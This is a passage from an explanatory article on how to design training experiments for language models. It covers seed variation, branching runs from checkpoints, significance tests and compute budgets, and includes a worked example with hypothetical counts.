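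Yamaguchi and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for better retrieval comes from their other settings. Retrieval improved in all 12 combinations of three network sizes and four text mixtures. If the combinations were independent and the method had no effect, all 12 would improve by chance about once in 4,000 times. But if the four mixtures at each size began from the same pre-pretrained network, there were only three independent starting points. In the worst case, where the starting point alone determined the direction of the effect, all 12 would improve by chance one time in eight.

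The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Yamaguchi and colleagues trained for much longer and used batches 16 times as large, which makes each gradient estimate less noisy. The number of seeds a study needs therefore depends on the setting and the measure, and a pilot study should estimate the variation for both.

### What to decide before training

A researcher who looks for anything unusual will probably find something. If a study measures 20 unrelated behaviours in 12 runs, and each has a 1% chance of looking unusual in any one run, there is about a 91% chance that at least one will look unusual. Exploring the first set of runs is fine, and the citrate users were also an unplanned discovery. But the researcher should then fix the definition of the outcome before testing it on new runs or branches.

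That definition needs a measure, a threshold and a time. In one of Yamaguchi and colleagues' longer runs, a pre-pretrained network scored 64% on the grammar test at the last checkpoint, while the ordinary network scored 80%. In another run, the score fell to 72% but recovered to 81% by the next reported checkpoint. Counting any low final score as a failure would include temporary dips. Requiring a low score at several consecutive checkpoints would exclude most of them.

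Initial weights and data order should also have separate seeds. In the three-seed comparison, each new seed changed both, so the results cannot show which one mattered. Twelve runs could instead combine four sets of initial weights with three data orders. If exactly three runs showed an unusual outcome, all three would share the same initial weights by chance only about 1.8% of the time. This design samples only four sets of initial weights, so twelve runs with new values for both seeds are better for estimating how often a rare outcome occurs.

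When only one run is unusual, the researcher can reuse its seeds one at a time. One group of new runs would keep the unusual run's initial weights and change the data order, and another would keep its data order and change the initial weights. If four of ten runs in the first group showed the unusual outcome and none of the 11 other original runs did, a difference at least this large in that direction would occur by chance about 3.5% of the time. If neither group showed it, the outcome may depend on a particular combination of weights and data order, or on randomness that the seeds don't control.

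Researchers should save checkpoints from every run, because nobody knows in advance which run will be interesting, and repeating a run with the same seed may not reproduce an unusual outcome.

### A worked design

Suppose a researcher trains 12 small language models to turn statements into questions, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, and one finishes with the wrong grammatical rule. A model counts as having the wrong rule if, at the end of training, it applies that rule to at least 80% of the test sentences. The researcher restarts this model's run 20 times from each of three checkpoints, with a new data order each time, and trains every restarted run to the original end point.

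A branch from 25% of the way through costs three quarters of a full run, so the 60 branches together cost as much as

20 × 0.75 + 20 × 0.50 + 20 × 0.25 = 30 full runs

The counts in this example are hypothetical:

| Point of restart | Cost in full runs | Branches with the wrong rule | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of training | 15 | 0 of 20 | 0% to 17% |
| 50% of training | 10 | 1 of 20 | 0.1% to 25% |
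| 75% of training | 5 | 9 of 20 | 23% to 68% |

The researcher can compare the last two points with Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often randomly dividing the ten successes between two groups of 20 would give a split at least as uneven as 1 and 9. This would happen about 0.8% of the time (p ≈ 0.008). Doubling p to allow for two comparisons between neighbouring checkpoints gives about 0.017, which is still below 0.05. The probability of success therefore seems to have risen between 50% and 75% of training. It may also have risen a little before then, but 0 and 1 successes are too similar to tell.

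The interpretation depends on whether the parent run already applied the wrong rule at the 75% checkpoint. If it did, the branches measured whether the rule persisted, not whether it had become more likely to appear. The citrate replays avoided this problem by starting only from clones that could not yet grow on citrate. If the parent had not yet acquired the rule, a 45% success rate means the outcome had become much more likely but still depended on chance in the last quarter of training.

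Twenty branches per point can reliably detect only large changes. If the true probability rose from 5% to 45%, this design would detect the rise at the 5% significance level about 82% of the time. It would detect a rise from 5% to 20% only about 17% of the time.

The next step is a narrower search, as in the coarse-to-fine method for digital organisms. Twenty branches from 62.5% of training would take as much compute as 7.5 more full runs. The researcher should also run new branches from both ends of the interval, because the largest of several measured jumps tends to look bigger than it is.

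### Branches and sibling runs

The 72 finished networks in the worked design are not 72 independent runs, because 60 of them are branches that share the initial weights and early training of one unusual parent. Ten of the branches acquired the wrong rule, but the best estimate of how often the recipe produces it is still 1/12, not 10/60. The branches can be used to estimate the probability of that outcome from each checkpoint of this particular parent run.

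Branching from all 12 runs would help, but less than the number of networks suggests. If each run has m branches, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of branches from the same run, the effective number of independent runs is

effective number = total branches / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 20 branches from each of 12 runs and a correlation of 0.5 between branches of the same run, the 240 networks provide about as much information as 23 independent runs. At a correlation of 0.9, they provide about as much as 13. Variance partitions separate founders from replicates because replicates of the same founder are also correlated.

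A single parent also gives a biased picture of how potential develops. The researcher chose it because it ended with the wrong rule, so its probability of doing so had to rise to 100%. The average probability over all possible runs of the recipe doesn't change during training, provided that the branches follow the same recipe to the same end point. Suppose that average is 1/12. Before the weights are set, every run has a probability of 1/12. At the end, one run in 12 is at 100% and the others are at zero. If the unusual run is at 45% three quarters of the way through, the 11 typical siblings would have to average about 5% to keep the overall average at 1/12.

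Branching the siblings that did not acquire the wrong rule shows whether the rise was particular to the unusual run. If their branches from 75% of training also often acquire the rule, that stage of training may make any network vulnerable, and the unusual run was just unlucky afterwards. If their branches almost never acquire it, something in the unusual run's history probably raised its chances. Ferguson and Lalejini suggest replaying unsuccessful populations too, although they did not do so in their demonstration.

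Restarting several siblings a few times each is better than restarting one sibling many times. Five branches from each of four siblings, at both 50% and 75% of training, would take as much compute as 15 full runs and bring the total to 57. But even if only the unusual run's branches acquired the rule, the comparison would involve only five independent histories. A randomly chosen run would rank first among five 20% of the time, so we would learn a lot about this run but little about how the outcome usually arises.

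To generalise, the researcher needs several runs with the outcome. If only chance were at work, three successful parents would all rank above three unsuccessful ones 5% of the time. If each run had a 1/12 probability of producing the outcome, finding three successful parents would take about 36 full runs on average.

### When full runs are too expensive

Yamaguchi and colleagues estimate that one standard training run for a network with 3 billion weights takes about 1,136 hours of GPU time (a GPU is the kind of processor used for training). At that rate, the worked design with sibling controls would need almost 65,000 hours, or about five and a half months on the 16 GPUs they used for the estimate. Few laboratories could devote that much GPU time to one unusual result.

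Branches take less compute than full runs because they share part of their training, but this sharing also makes the networks more alike. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that late branches lose most of the disagreement between independent runs. Branches that start early enough to keep nearly all of it save almost no training. Late branches are therefore good for studying the end of one run but poor for measuring how much a recipe's results vary.

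Smaller networks make many full runs possible. They are useful for testing a design and finding out which outcomes vary, but the rates of those outcomes may not apply to larger networks. In Zhao and colleagues' addition task, for example, the share of seeds that succeeded changed with network size. A researcher can train many seeds at two or three small sizes and a few at the largest size the compute budget allows, then check whether the rate changes with size before relying on it.

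Researchers can also repeat only part of a study. Riazhskykh and colleagues recommend several runs for at least some of the experiments. Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the setting that had shown the largest gain among networks of its size. The gain held up, but this is weaker evidence about settings where the effect was close to zero. Choosing settings at random would give a fairer estimate of seed variation across the study, while repeating the borderline ones would do more to settle doubtful conclusions.

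Public collections with several seeds and saved checkpoints, such as PolyPythias and MultiBERTs, let researchers study variation without paying for pretraining. But Saphra told Quanta Magazine that companies rarely share intermediate checkpoints, and that access to more than one run of a large model is even rarer. A study of a single run can show that an outcome is possible, but not how often the training recipe would produce it.
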